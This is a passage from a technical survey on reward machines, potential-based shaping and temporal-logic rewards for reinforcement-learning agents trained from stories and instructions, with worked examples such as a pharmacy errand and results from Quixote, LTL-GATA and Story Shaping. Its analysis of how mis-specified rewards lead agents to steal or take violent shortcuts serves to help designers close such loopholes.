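The table gives the reward including shaping, first with Φ = v and then with Φ = −v. "Waiting" means any step that leaves the machine state unchanged, even if the agent is walking.

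| Machine state | v | Waiting, Φ = v | Advancing, Φ = v | Waiting, Φ = −v | Advancing, Φ = −v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: nothing yet | 0.729 | −0.0729 | 0 | 0.0729 | 0 |
| u₁ or u₂: one of the two | 0.81 | −0.081 | 0 | 0.081 | 0 |
| u₃: both | 0.9 | −0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| u₄: medicine bought | 1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |

The first entry is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 = −0.0729. Advancing from u₀ gives 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0. With Φ = v, the reward is therefore slightly negative at every step without an event and zero when an event is completed.

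Toro Icarte and colleagues use the negated values, Φ = −v, which they say encourages the agent to move towards completing the task. In their coffee example, the agent receives a reward of 0.09 per step before it has the coffee and 0.1 per step afterwards. The step that fetches the coffee gives 0, so waiting would give a higher reward on that step. The last transition compensates for this by giving 2 instead of 1.

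Both signs leave the optimal policies unchanged, as the discounted returns show.

| Behaviour | No shaping | Φ = v | Φ = −v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora's errand in 30 steps | 0.047 | −0.682 | 0.776 |
| wandering forever without completing an event | 0 | −0.729 | 0.729 |
| stealing the medicine, which ends the episode | 0 | −0.729 | 0.729 |

Each column differs from the first by the same amount in every row, so the errand always wins by 0.047. An agent that waits forever with Φ = −v collects 0.0729 + 0.9 × 0.0729 + …, which adds up to 0.729. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) summarises the guarantee by saying that no cycle of states has a net gain from shaping. That is true without discounting. With discounting and negative potentials, a cycle can bring a gain, as waiting does here, but the gain never changes which policy is best.

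### Same optimum, different learning

The sign of the potential doesn't affect what the agent should learn, but it can affect how quickly the agent learns it. If all estimates start at zero and α is 0.5, waiting once in u₀ with Φ = −v raises the estimate for waiting to 0.036, while advancing leaves its estimate at zero. A greedy agent would therefore keep waiting at first. With Φ = v, the estimate for waiting falls to −0.036, so advancing immediately has the higher estimate.

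The starting estimates matter because shaping is equivalent to changing them. An agent that learns with shaping from an initial estimate Q₀ behaves like one that learns without shaping from Q₀ + Φ. In the two grid experiments, Toro Icarte and colleagues started every estimate at 2 so that the agent would try everything before settling on a policy. For Nora's machine, Φ = −v would lower the 2 to 1.271, 1.19, 1.1 and 1 along the chain. No return can exceed 1, so these estimates are still optimistic enough to make the agent explore, but learning corrects them sooner. This may partly explain why shaping with negated values sped up both CRM and plain Q-learning in the grids.

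*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows how much the starting estimates can matter. An agent in a 25 by 25 grid was given the best possible potential, the true optimal value of each state. Under this potential, every optimal action earns exactly 0 and every other action earns less. Agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 still failed to converge within 100,000 steps. Starting at 0 worked quickly but left the agent unsteady for a long time, because untried actions looked as good as optimal ones. Changing the starting estimates by 0.01 solved this.

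Outside grids, shaping over machine states has a poor record. It did not help in Toro Icarte and colleagues' continuous environments, and it made every method worse when agents learned all ten water-world tasks together. It also made HRM worse in the office grid, for reasons the team could not identify. In *RECREG* (2026), which trains agents to obey safety rules written as automata, automatically computed potentials slightly destabilised learning, and the agents settled on worse policies. Cycle-based shaping, another scheme in the same experiments, made learning more stable and reached the optimum. The theorem only covers which policies are optimal, so it does not guarantee that an agent with limited training will find one.

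### When the episode ends early

The guarantee requires the potential to be zero at the end. This is easy to arrange for "done" and "fail", but with Φ = −v the agent then receives 0.729 when it steals the medicine, because the potential rises from −0.729 to zero. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out the same problem with a robot that receives 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration. Giving bad endings a different potential would break the guarantee. With Φ = v, the agent receives −0.729 when it steals the medicine, which is a more useful signal.

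Time limits are easier to overlook. If a limit stops the episode after N steps while the machine is in u₄, the sum keeps the extra term γᴺΦ(u₄). This term depends on what the agent did, so it can change which policy is optimal.

Suppose the agent has bought the medicine and has one step left. A risky shortcut gets it home with probability 0.8 and otherwise fails. Without shaping, the shortcut is worth 0.8 and standing still is worth 0. With Φ = v, the shortcut has an expected reward of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, while standing still has a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, so the agent stays in the street with the medicine. With Φ = −v, the leftover term instead penalises progress. An agent that runs out of time after 20 steps gets a lower return if it reached u₄ than if it never left the house.

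Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, corrects this by setting the last potential to zero whenever the episode stops, including at a time limit. Standing still then earns 0 − 1 = −1, so the shortcut is the better choice again. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) notes that the correction also works when episodes end at different times. The correction is unnecessary if the learning algorithm treats the time limit as an interruption and still adds its estimate of the next state's value, because the sum then has no last term.

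### Progress between events

Potentials over machine states give every step a reward, but that reward doesn't change between events. After leaving the house, the agent loses 0.0729 at each step whether it walks towards the clinic or turns round. Adalat and Belardinelli (2026), in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, criticise machine-based shaping for ignoring the environment's states and actions. To reward steps in the right direction, the potential has to depend on x as well as u.

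A simple method is to raise the potential evenly from one machine state's value to the next. Getting the prescription takes at least six steps: leave the house, walk three squares, enter the clinic and ask. The potential rises from 0.729 to 0.81 over these steps, so each adds 0.0135. The first step out of the house then gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.7425 − 0.729 = −0.061, compared with −0.073 for staying indoors. Both rewards are negative, but the agent can now tell the two actions apart.

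Müller and Kudenko explain why a step in the right direction can still have a negative reward. With a positive potential, the shaping reward is negative whenever the potential rises by less than Φ(x)(1 − γ)/γ. At the house, that threshold is 0.081, which equals the entire rise in potential to the next event, so no single step can reach it.

Müller and Kudenko suggest shifting the potential of all non-terminal states by a constant. If the designer subtracts 0.67, every step between such states earns 0.067 more. Leaving the house now earns 0.006 and staying indoors earns −0.006, as the designer wants. But the same constant doesn't work in u₃, where the potential is higher and the first step towards the pharmacy still earns −0.010. The shift also reduces the immediate penalty for theft in u₀ from 0.729 to 0.059, because terminal potentials must stay at zero. They prove that a smoothly varying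 potential cannot in general give every improvement a positive reward and every setback a negative one.

Counting the steps to the next event is easy on the street, but a robot arm needs another measure of progress. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o to write one. GPT-4o splits a task into subtasks such as "move to object" and "grasp object". It then writes one Python function that identifies the current subtask from the state and another that measures overall progress. The second function serves as the potential, and the agent also receives a bonus for success.

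They tested this on simulated robot tasks from two collections, Meta-World and ManiSkill, with five runs per task. On two of the hardest tasks, taking an object out of a hole and lifting a peg upright, their agents succeeded nearly every time, while the baseline methods succeeded less than 15% of the time. Their formula as written makes no exception for the last step of an episode, so the proof that the optimum is unchanged may not cover tasks with a time limit.

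This method has a further difficulty with stories. The program identifies the subtask from the current state alone, so it could not distinguish a thief outside the pharmacy from a customer. Combining a machine state with a measure of progress avoids this. Parac and Ardon do so in RM-VLM, estimating progress from images. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) adapts the potential to cases where the agent has only a probability for each machine state.

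### Formulas with degrees of truth

Another approach starts from the formula instead of the machine. In LTLf, "the agent eventually reaches the pharmacy" is either true or false for an episode, so an agent that turned back one square short gets the same result as one that never left home. Quantitative semantics replace true or false with a number.

An early version is truncated linear temporal logic, which Li, Vasile and Belta (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, designed for robots. Its basic statements are comparisons, such as "the distance d to the pharmacy is less than 0.5". The robustness of this statement is 0.5 − d, which is positive when the statement is true and negative when it is false. Robustness of longer formulas follows from a few rules:

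- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the lower of two values, and "or" the higher.
- "Always" takes the lowest value over the episode, and "eventually" the highest.

An agent that turns back at square 7 has a robustness of −1.5 for "eventually reaches the pharmacy", and an agent that arrives has 0.5. The logic also has a "then" operator, which requires the first event to happen at some point before the second. This is the lenient reading of "she bought it, then went home".

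Li, Vasile and Belta tested the reward on a simulated arm with three joints. It did about as well as a carefully tuned distance-based reward when the arm had to reach one goal around two obstacles, and much better when the arm had to visit three goals in order. The arm learned nothing useful on the three-goal task from a reward given only for complete visits. A real Baxter robot also learned to put bread in a toaster better with the new reward than with a hand-designed one. However, the researchers scored all the methods by robustness, which only their own method used in training.

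The reward also has a limitation for step-by-step learning, because the highest value over an episode is only known once the episode ends. The agent therefore receives a single number, which is more informative than "true" or "false" but arrives just as late.

Adalat and Belardinelli remove the delay. In their version, every proposition has a value between 0 and 1, "not" subtracts the value from 1, and the rules for the other operators stay the same. A program turns the formula into a reward monitor, an automaton with registers that store numbers. For "eventually", a register holds the highest value so far. After each step, the monitor updates the registers and gives a reward equal to the current value of the whole formula multiplied by a weight ρ.

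Suppose the proposition "at the clinic" has the value 1 − d/9, where d is the agent's distance from the clinic in squares. As the agent walks there from the house, "eventually at the clinic" gives rewards of 0.67, 0.78, 0.89 and 1. A monitor that used only true and false would give 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the agent violates a safety formula such as □¬s (never steal), the monitor replaces all later rewards with zero or a fixed penalty, so the agent cannot make up for stealing by reaching the clinic.

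They compared these monitors with Boolean ones, which use only true and false, and with each environment's hand-written reward. The table gives average task completion over training, in percent, a score the agents never received.

| Environment | Hand-written reward | Boolean monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 99.1 | 4.8 | 94.8 |
| Cartpole | 44.7 | 30.9 | 33.3 |
| Mountain Car | 39.8 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
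| Pendulum | 74.4 | 45.0 | 72.1 |
| Frozen Lake | 58.9 | 62.2 | 59.0 |
| Cliff Walking | 85.3 | 84.4 | 85.0 |
| Taxi | 71.2 | 46.5 | 52.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 16.8 | 7.4 | 14.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.6 |
| Island Navigation | 96.8 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Conveyor Belt | 61.0 | 27.1 | 28.7 |
| Sokoban | 50.2 | 52.0 | 53.2 |

The quantitative monitor beat the Boolean one in eleven of the twelve environments. The gain was very large for Acrobot, a two-part arm that has to swing upwards, and large for Pendulum, but under eight points everywhere else. On Frozen Lake the Boolean monitor did better, which contradicts Adalat and Belardinelli's claim that the quantitative one always does at least as well. Hand-written rewards were better in nine environments. The scoring may favour the quantitative monitors, since for Cartpole the completion score averages the same two quantities that the monitor's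 formulas use.

The gains were small in grids partly because straight-line distance ignores walls, which makes it a poor measure of progress. Adalat and Belardinelli often used true-or-false propositions instead. Progress is also hard to measure in stories, because many events, such as Nora getting a prescription, have no natural halfway point.

In the monitors' formal model, the policy receives the environment state and the monitor's state, but not the registers. Two agents can stand on the same square with the monitor in the same state and still earn different rewards, because one of them has been closer to the clinic before. For the reward to be Markovian, the policy would also need the register values.

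The monitor also rewards the level of progress at every step, whereas potential-based shaping rewards the change in progress. If reaching the clinic ended the episode, an agent with γ = 0.9 would do better to stop one square short, where it could collect 0.89 at every step, for a discounted total of 8.9, instead of a single reward of 1. The designer can avoid this by letting the episode continue after success, or by using the formula's value as a potential and giving a separate reward for completion.

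### An order without amounts

A story gives the order of events but not the size of the reward for each one. Nora's story doesn't specify whether buying the medicine should earn a reward of 1 or 10, or how that reward should compare with the one for getting home.

If only the last event carries a reward, the size of that reward doesn't change which policies are optimal, because doubling it doubles every return. The potentials are calculated from the same reward, so they double too. The designer then only has to specify the order of events and one arbitrary reward, which is a good reason to prefer shaping to a separate bonus for each event.

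The sizes of rewards start to matter when the designer adds a second amount, such as a penalty. In the first version of the errand, with γ = 0.95 and a reward of 10 for bringing the medicine home by any means, a penalty of 5 made theft worse than buying. With a penalty of 1, the discounted return would be 2.67 for stealing and 2.26 for buying, so the agent would learn to steal. Nora pays in the story, but the designer has to decide how bad stealing is. Making theft a terminal failure avoids choosing a number, as long as failing early doesn't let the agent escape other negative rewards.

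*RLAF* (2025) avoids setting the reward amounts by hand. An automaton compares whole episodes, and the program learns a reward function that agrees with those comparisons. This suits stories, because judging which of two episodes follows the story better is easier than putting a number on each event. But the designer still has to decide whether an agent that steals the medicine and gets home ranks above one that does everything honestly and runs out of time.

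## Agents trained from stories and written instructions

Quixote, which Harrison and colleagues built in 2016, needed both an order of events and reward amounts. It learned a version of the pharmacy errand from stories, two years before Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines. Later projects trained agents from written recipes, a single short story and a children's comic strip. These are mostly older experiments with small agents in simple worlds, so they are weak evidence about what current systems could do. Their failures still matter because several come from loopholes in the reward, which a stronger learner would only find faster.

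### Quixote's trajectory tree

The full Pharmacy World has a house, a bank, a pharmacy, a clinic and a doctor's office. The agent can ask for an examination at the clinic or the doctor's office, though this sometimes fails. It can buy strong drugs with a prescription and money, and weak ones with money alone. It can also steal the money or the drugs. The errand ends when the agent brings either drug home.

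Quixote merges its stories into a trajectory tree, in which every path from the root is the beginning of at least one story. To add a story, the program starts at the root and looks for the story's first event among the nodes directly below. If it finds the event, it moves to that node. Otherwise, it adds a new one. It then repeats this for the next event.

The agent's current node is part of its state. When the agent completes an event directly below that node, it moves down the tree and earns a reward. Any other step leaves it where it is and costs 1. The tree therefore works as a reward machine, although Harrison and colleagues did not call it one:

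- The machine states are the nodes of the tree.
- δᵤ(u, σ) is the node below u whose event is in the label σ, or u itself if there is none.
- δᵣ(u, σ) is 10 × w if the machine advances and −1 if it does not.

Here w is the share of stories that contain the event. An event that appears in every story earns 10, and one that appears in half of them earns 5. Harrison and colleagues chose the base value of 10 because it produced acceptable behaviour in this world, and they expected other worlds to need other values.

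The tree is larger than a reward machine needs to be. For Nora's errand, where the clinic and the bank can come in either order, the tree has nine nodes, while the machine built from the partial order has six states, not counting failure. An agent using the tree has to learn the walk from the pharmacy to the house twice, once for each order. Harrison and colleagues accepted the longer training because it only has to happen once per environment.

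In the design, a program uses the plot-graph method to clean up stories from many people. The researchers skipped this stage in their experiment and used the 213 stories from Harrison and Riedl's hand-drawn plot graph, which produce a tree of 827 nodes. They matched the nodes to the agent's actions by hand. Most nodes correspond to one action, but "get prescription" corresponds to an examination that succeeds, so the reward depends on the outcome.

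Because the stories are generated from a graph, an event's weight w measures how many of the possible sequences contain it, which depends on how the graph branches. If the stories came from a crowd, w would measure how many people thought the event worth mentioning. The weights also affect how long a detour the agent will take to include an event. Since there is no discounting, an optional event worth 5 makes a detour of up to five steps worthwhile.

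### What the agent learned

The agent trained for 200,000 episodes with Q-learning, using γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5. It chose random actions 80% of the time at first and less often later. Harrison and colleagues then checked whether the learned behaviour matched a path in the tree. It did in all three possible cases:

- If the first examination succeeds, the agent goes to the clinic, the bank and the pharmacy, buys the strong drugs and goes home.
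- If the first examination fails, the agent gets the money from the bank and then tries the doctor's office.
- If both examinations fail, the agent buys the weak drugs.

A user study tested whether this behaviour looked human. The researchers compared Quixote's agent with a baseline agent, which earned a reward only for bringing drugs home, and with a scripted agent that copied what at least two of three human players had done. The 83 participants made 199 comparisons. In each one, they watched a pair of replays and chose the more humanlike one or said that the two were equal. The table gives the number of answers.

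| Examinations | Quixote / baseline / equal | Quixote / human script / equal |
|---|---|---|
| none fails | 23 / 2 / 7 | 3 / 9 / 21 |
| the first fails | 28 / 10 / 4 | 3 / 13 / 9 |
| both fail | 23 / 8 / 3 | 8 / 20 / 5 |

Participants preferred Quixote to the baseline in 74 of 108 comparisons. In 91 comparisons between Quixote and the human script, they preferred the script in 42 and Quixote in 14. The answers are noisy. When no examination failed, Quixote and the human script behaved identically, yet 12 of 33 answers picked one as more humanlike.

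When an examination failed, the human players kept trying to get a prescription before doing anything else. Quixote's agent went to the bank in between because that was more efficient. The tree allows both orders, since it records which sequences are permitted but not which of those people would find natural. Harrison and colleagues suggested adding a general preference for finishing one task before starting the next.

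### Two ways to bring back stealing

Harrison and colleagues then tested less perfect mappings. In the first test, they removed single events from the tree, as if a program had failed to match them to any action. Most removals did no harm. Without "go to the bank", for example, the agent still has to enter the bank to withdraw money, and it can learn that step by itself. But the agent stole when they removed "withdraw money", "buy strong drugs" or "buy weak drugs".

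In the second test, a program matched events to actions by their wording. It turned each word into a list of numbers with word2vec, a method that gives similar lists to words used in similar contexts. It then averaged the lists for each event and each action label, and accepted a match if the two averages were similar enough. One event could match several actions, as when "Go to pharmacy" matched both entering and leaving the pharmacy. This was harmless because the agent has to enter the pharmacy before it can leave, and entering already advances the story.

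"Buy strong drugs" matched both "purchase strong drugs" and "pick up strong drugs". In this world, picking up drugs without asking the pharmacist is stealing. The agent learned to steal unless the reward for the purchase was high enough.

Both results follow from simple arithmetic. Buying the drugs takes two actions, asking and paying, while stealing them takes one. Suppose "buy strong drugs" occurs in 60% of the stories, so completing it earns 6. (The 60% and the match scores below are invented.) The table gives the total reward for these actions at the counter.

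| How the program maps "buy strong drugs" | Ask, then pay | Pick up | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the purchase only | −1 + 6 = 5 | −1 | buy |
| to nothing; the event is missing | −1 − 1 = −2 | −1 | steal |
| to both, with equal rewards | −1 + 6 = 5 | 6 | steal |
| to both, weighted by match scores of 0.9 and 0.7 | −1 + 5.4 = 4.4 | 4.2 | buy |
| to both, weighted by match scores of 0.8 and 0.7 | −1 + 4.8 = 3.8 | 4.2 | steal |

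With the correct mapping, an agent that steals loses the 6 and stays at the same node, so it cannot earn the reward for going home either. If the event is missing, the tree leads straight from entering the pharmacy to going home, and the buyer and the thief earn the same from then on. Theft is then better by 1, the penalty for the extra step that buying takes. Raising the rewards for the other events does not help, because both agents collect them.

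If both actions count as buying and earn the same reward R, buying brings R − 1 and stealing brings R, so stealing again brings 1 more, however large R is. For the agent to prefer buying, the reward for the purchase must exceed the reward for the theft by more than 1. Harrison and colleagues suggest weighting each reward by the program's confidence in the match, as in the last two rows. The size of the base reward can then change which action the agent chooses. With a base of 20 instead of 10, the last row would become 8.6 for buying and 8.4 for stealing, so the agent would buy.

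That repair depends on how similar the words are, which has nothing to do with whether an action is acceptable. The agent can also still earn the rewards for the earlier events. If those rewards outweigh the penalty for walking, its best plan is to get a prescription, withdraw the money, and then steal the drugs instead of paying for them. Harrison and colleagues concluded that the designer has to tune the rewards precisely wherever an event has an unacceptable alternative. The machine for Nora's errand doesn't need this tuning, because it has a separate proposition for theft that leads to failure.

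### Recipes as formulas

Tuli, Li and colleagues used temporal logic to train agents from written instructions in *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (2022). Their agents played cooking games in TextWorld, a framework for text-only games. The agent reads a description of the room and picks a command from a list. A cookbook contains the recipe. The agent earns a point for each ingredient it collects and each preparation step it completes, as well as for preparing the meal and for eating it, but it earns none for opening the cookbook.

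Tuli and colleagues started from GATA, then one of the best agents for these games. GATA stores its estimate of the game state as a graph of facts, such as "the potato is on the counter". It had access to the instructions as plain text but barely used them. On the first two levels they tested, it opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games. Removing the instructions from the text made little difference to its score. Forcing it to open the cookbook at the start did not help, so failing to open it was not the only problem.

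Their own agent, LTL-GATA, also gets the instructions as formulas. A hand-written program produces up to three, depending on the game:

- ◇(in the kitchen), for games with several rooms
- ○(cookbook examined)
- a formula that joins all the steps of the recipe with "and"

For a recipe that says to chop a red potato, fry it and prepare the meal, the third formula is

◇(has potato) ∧ ◇(potato chopped) ∧ ◇(potato fried) ∧ ◇(meal prepared) ∧ ◇(meal eaten)

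The program reads the text only twice per game, at the start and when the agent opens the cookbook. A method called progression tracks what remains to be done by rewriting the formula after every step, as a compiler does when it turns a formula into an automaton. Once the agent picks up the potato, for example, ◇(has potato) is true and drops out. The policy receives the remaining formula as input, so the formula serves the same purpose as a machine state. If several instructions are waiting, the agent works through them in order.

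The labels come from GATA's belief graph, which the agent learns to build from the text. Tuli and colleagues describe the graph as highly accurate, but it could not represent that the agent had examined the cookbook. Their *Supplementary Material to Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games* (2022) explains that they had to add this fact to the training data, because otherwise the agent could never have completed the instruction.

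The agent's reward is the game's own points plus a bonus:

- +1 when an instruction becomes true
- −1 when an instruction becomes false, which also ends the episode
- 0 otherwise

The agent gets the bonus only for completing a whole instruction, so chopping the potato alone earns no bonus. The penalty can apply only to the cookbook instruction, because ○(cookbook examined) becomes false if the agent does anything else at the next step. A formula built from ◇ never becomes false while the game continues, since the agent might still complete it later.

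### Gains and their causes

Tuli and colleagues trained each agent for 100,000 episodes on either 20 or 100 games, then tested it on 20 others at each difficulty level. They averaged the results over three training runs. They also fixed two errors they found in GATA's published code, which improved its performance considerably, and used the corrected version as the baseline.

LTL-GATA earned more points and finished more meals than GATA. The gap was especially clear on the level where the recipe requires cutting and cooking an ingredient. The original GATA models earned almost 40% of the available points there but finished almost no meals. The share of games finished was about 60% as large as the share of points earned for the corrected GATA models, and about 82% as large for LTL-GATA. On the level with nine rooms, the gain was smaller because both agents often failed to find the kitchen.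 Most other results appear only as bar charts.

The team also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Without progression, the agent kept seeing the original formula after it had completed some of the steps, and it did worse than the baselines. Removing only the bonus or only the rule that ends the episode after a violation did little harm. When both were removed, the agent stopped opening the cookbook, so it never received the recipe formula and its performance fell to GATA's level. The additional reward therefore mainly taught the agent to read the recipe. GATA did no better when it was made to read the recipe, so much of the improvement probably came from having an up-to-date list of what was left to do.

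The recipe formula leaves out the order of its steps, so an agent can satisfy it by frying the potato before chopping it, although the text lists chopping first. Tuli and colleagues did this on purpose and relied on the game to enforce any order it requires. Their method keeps the order between instructions, so the agent has to reach the kitchen before it opens the cookbook, and open the cookbook before it gets the recipe. Leaving out the order of the recipe steps works in a game whose rules prevent the agent from eating a meal before preparing it. If a pharmacist sold medicine without checking for a prescription, a formula of this form would give full credit to an agent that bought the medicine first and got the prescription afterwards.

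The team tested whether a language model could replace the hand-written translator by giving GPT-3 six examples and 234 texts to translate. The largest version got 93.2% exactly right and another 5.6% right except for brackets and spaces. The smallest version got every formula wrong, and its output included invented propositions such as "banana is frozen". The recipes all follow one template and the formulas all have the same form, so translating them is far easier than translating a story.

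### A story as a set of facts

*Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023) ignores the order of story events entirely. The method needs only one short story. In one of the paper's examples, the narrator wakes up, eats a Pop-Tart, takes a shower and starts work. A program turns each sentence into triples of subject, relation and object. For example, "I drink coffee in the kitchen" becomes (you, drink, coffee) and (you, in, kitchen). The triples from the whole story form a knowledge graph.

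As the agent plays a text game, it builds a second knowledge graph of its own world and actions. If a step adds n triples that also appear in the story's graph, the agent earns a bonus proportional to n. It earns a smaller or larger bonus, depending on the settings, for discovering new facts of any kind:

reward = game score + α × ρ × n + β × (new facts discovered)

The designer sets the weights α, β and ρ. Peng and colleagues say they intentionally leave the order of events out of the story's graph, and they expect the agent to discover necessary orders by trial and error. This is reasonable for a single story, because one story isn't enough to show which of its orderings matter. It also makes the method tolerant of errors. If a story event is impossible in the game, the agent never earns a reward for it, whereas a tree or a strict formula that required the event would leave the agent stuck.

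They tested the method on three everyday games, with 20 test runs each. The "story score" in the table is the bonus for matching the story. In each pair, the agent with the story comes first.

| Game | Games won | Average steps | Average story score |
|---|---|---|---|
| getting ready for work | 100% and 100% | 16.30 and 7.25 | 3.90 and 0.40 |
| buying clothes | 100% and 100% | 12.35 and 6.30 | 3.70 and 0.90 |
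| seeing a doctor | 95% and 95% | 19.15 and 14.30 | 6.70 and 0.70 |

The agents with a story took longer routes but won just as often. Their higher story scores are expected because only they trained on that bonus, so the judgments of human readers are better evidence. For the first two games, 64% and 67% of the readers thought the agent with the story showed more common sense, while 9% and 8% chose the other agent. For the visit to the doctor, the difference was not statistically significant. The groups were small, with at least ten readers for each pair of games.

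The method also worked with stories that ChatGPT wrote without knowledge of the games. One story about buying clothes included a step for consulting a directory in the shopping centre, but the game had no directory. The agent skipped that step, tried on the clothes, paid and left with them. Agents trained with ChatGPT's stories completed every test game.

The harm from ignoring order does not show up in these games, because their rules put the important events in sequence anyway. In the clothes shop, the agent with the story and the one without it both paid before taking the clothes. The researchers did not test a case where two orders were possible and only one was acceptable.

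### Judging one sentence at a time

Models can also learn from stories which actions are acceptable. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, an American comic strip that teaches children how to behave. Gallant always does the right thing and Goofus the wrong thing, so each sentence comes with a label. The researchers replaced the names with pronouns and trained classifiers on half of the 1,387 sentences.

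The best classifier labelled 90.8% of the remaining sentences correctly. Without further training, it got 74.1% right on plot ideas from *Plotto*, a 1920s handbook for writers. On summaries of science-fiction stories, the best result without further training was 73.1%, from a different model. After further training on some labelled examples from each source, the best accuracies rose to 83.8% on *Plotto* and 87.4% on the science-fiction summaries.

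The classifier scores one sentence at a time. Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that whether an action is appropriate can depend on earlier events, which their models do not consider. A classifier could learn that "he finished his chores before playing" describes good behaviour, because the sentence itself gives the order. If the chores and the playing are in separate sentences, the classifier cannot use their order. Similarly, "He walked home with the medicine" gets the same score whether or not an earlier sentence says he paid for it.

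*Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) used this classifier to train agents in TextWorld. People wrote short descriptions of the agent's possible actions, and the classifier scored each one. Two of the three methods tested multiply the game's reward by a number based on the score, and the third uses the score to change how likely the agent is to choose each action.

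One of their games has the same structure as the pharmacy errand. A superhero has to stop a bank robbery, and the violent route, which includes beating an informant, is shorter than the peaceful one. An agent trained only on the game's reward learned the violent route. Agents trained with the multiplied rewards almost always took the peaceful route, and the agent trained with the third method usually did.

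Scoring each action separately was enough here because beating somebody is wrong whatever happened earlier. Even so, the scores were unreliable. On average, the classifier rated "annoy teammates" as probably acceptable and "go south" as probably unacceptable. The results also depended on how the actions were worded. People had written three sets of action descriptions, and the agent learned to strongly prefer peaceful actions with two of them but learned a mixture of peaceful and violent actions with the third.

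The table compares how the four methods handle order, using the example of the nurse who checked the dose and then gave the injection. In this example, the world allows the two actions in either order. The table ignores step penalties and assumes that each event occurs in every story.

| Method | Check, then inject | Inject, then check |
|---|---|---|
| Quixote's tree | 10 + 10 | 10, for the check only |
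| Tuli and colleagues' recipe formula | 1 | 1 |
| *Story Shaping* | bonus for both facts | the same bonus |
| *Learning Norms from Stories* | one score for each action | the same two scores |

Only Quixote's tree distinguishes the two episodes. But it ignores events that happen too early, so an agent that injects, checks and injects again would still collect the full reward of 20. The tree would need a path to failure to rule that out.

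### Stories and reward machines since 2025

More recent work on norms from stories still deals with single actions. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) adds 819 pictures to the comic-strip texts and labels the actions with the social principles they follow or break, from a list of 27. Because people often disagreed about which principle applied, the researchers had GPT-4o propose the labels and asked people to check them.

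Recent systems that do use explicit reward machines start from descriptions of tasks. Creus Castanyer and colleagues give a language model a written task and a picture. Parac, Ardon and colleagues give one a set of task descriptions and a summary of the environment's physical rules. Their model first proposes one list of propositions for all the tasks, then splits each task into small machines and combines them. A task description gives the agent's goal directly, so the program does not have to separate it from flashbacks, incidental events or the storyteller's habits.

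Other recent work uses reinforcement learning to train systems to write stories rather than carry them out. *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026) trains language models to retell stories and rewards them for a complete narrative structure. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) trains a model to judge stories and uses its judgments to improve a story-writing model. We found no agent from 2025 or 2026 that learns from narrative text through an explicit reward machine.

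## Choosing the propositions

Quixote's agent began to steal when the researchers removed the purchase event from its tree. A reward machine has the same weakness if its list of propositions is too short, and a brief proof shows when a list is too short.

### Episodes with the same labels

A reward machine runs on the label trace rather than on the episode itself, as *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) sets out.

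A simple reward machine, however many states it has, gives the same rewards to any two episodes with the same label trace σ₁, …, σₙ. The machine starts both episodes in u₀. If it is in the same state u in both before step t, then in both it moves to δᵤ(u, σₜ) and gives the reward δᵣ(u, σₜ). By induction, the machine states and the rewards agree at every step.

We can apply this to Nora's errand by keeping p, m and r but replacing "buys the medicine" and "takes the medicine without paying" with a single proposition h, "holds medicine". Suppose a second agent, the thief, copies Nora's thirty steps, except that at step 19 it takes the medicine off the shelf without paying. Both agents produce {p} at step 7, {m} at step 12, {h} from step 19 to step 29, and {h, r} at step 30, so they earn the same rewards.

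The proof covers only simple reward machines. In the general version that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, the reward can also depend on the action, so the designer can penalise the theft at step 19. But this machine still changes state only on labels, so after step 19 it has no record of the theft and cannot withhold a later reward because of it.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* states that the labels must preserve enough of the history to determine the rewards and the end of the episode. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, note that simple machines need suitable labels even for Markovian rewards. If the agent should earn a reward on one particular square, some label has to distinguish that square from the others. Wrong labels can be as harmful as missing ones. In an example from *Joint Learning of Reward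 Machines and Policies* (2022), the estimated labels place the robot at an office one step before it arrives, so no reward machine can reproduce the correct rewards.

### Checking pairs of behaviour

The proof suggests a test to run before training. The designer lists pairs of behaviours that a storyteller would judge differently, writes out their label traces, and compares the traces. The most useful pairs differ in only one respect. This table shows the test applied to the vocabulary p, m, h and r.

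| Acceptable | Less acceptable | Do the labels differ? | Proposition to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| buys the medicine | takes it off the shelf | no | "buys the medicine" |
| goes home with the medicine | goes home without it | yes | none |
| steals it, then goes back and pays | steals it, then goes back and does not pay | no | "pays for medicine taken earlier" |

Two traces can also differ for an irrelevant reason, such as timing. Suppose the vocabulary contains only h and r. The quick thief has the medicine at step 12 and Nora has it at step 19, so their traces differ. A machine could tell them apart by counting steps, but it would then be rewarding slowness. The difference disappears if the thief waits seven steps before taking the medicine, so the designer should compare the traces again after matching their timing.

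A superfluous proposition does less harm than a missing one, which makes the right reward impossible. Going to the clinic first and going to the bank first produce different labels, but the machine can still give both the same reward, so an unnecessary distinction only adds work.

### States and events

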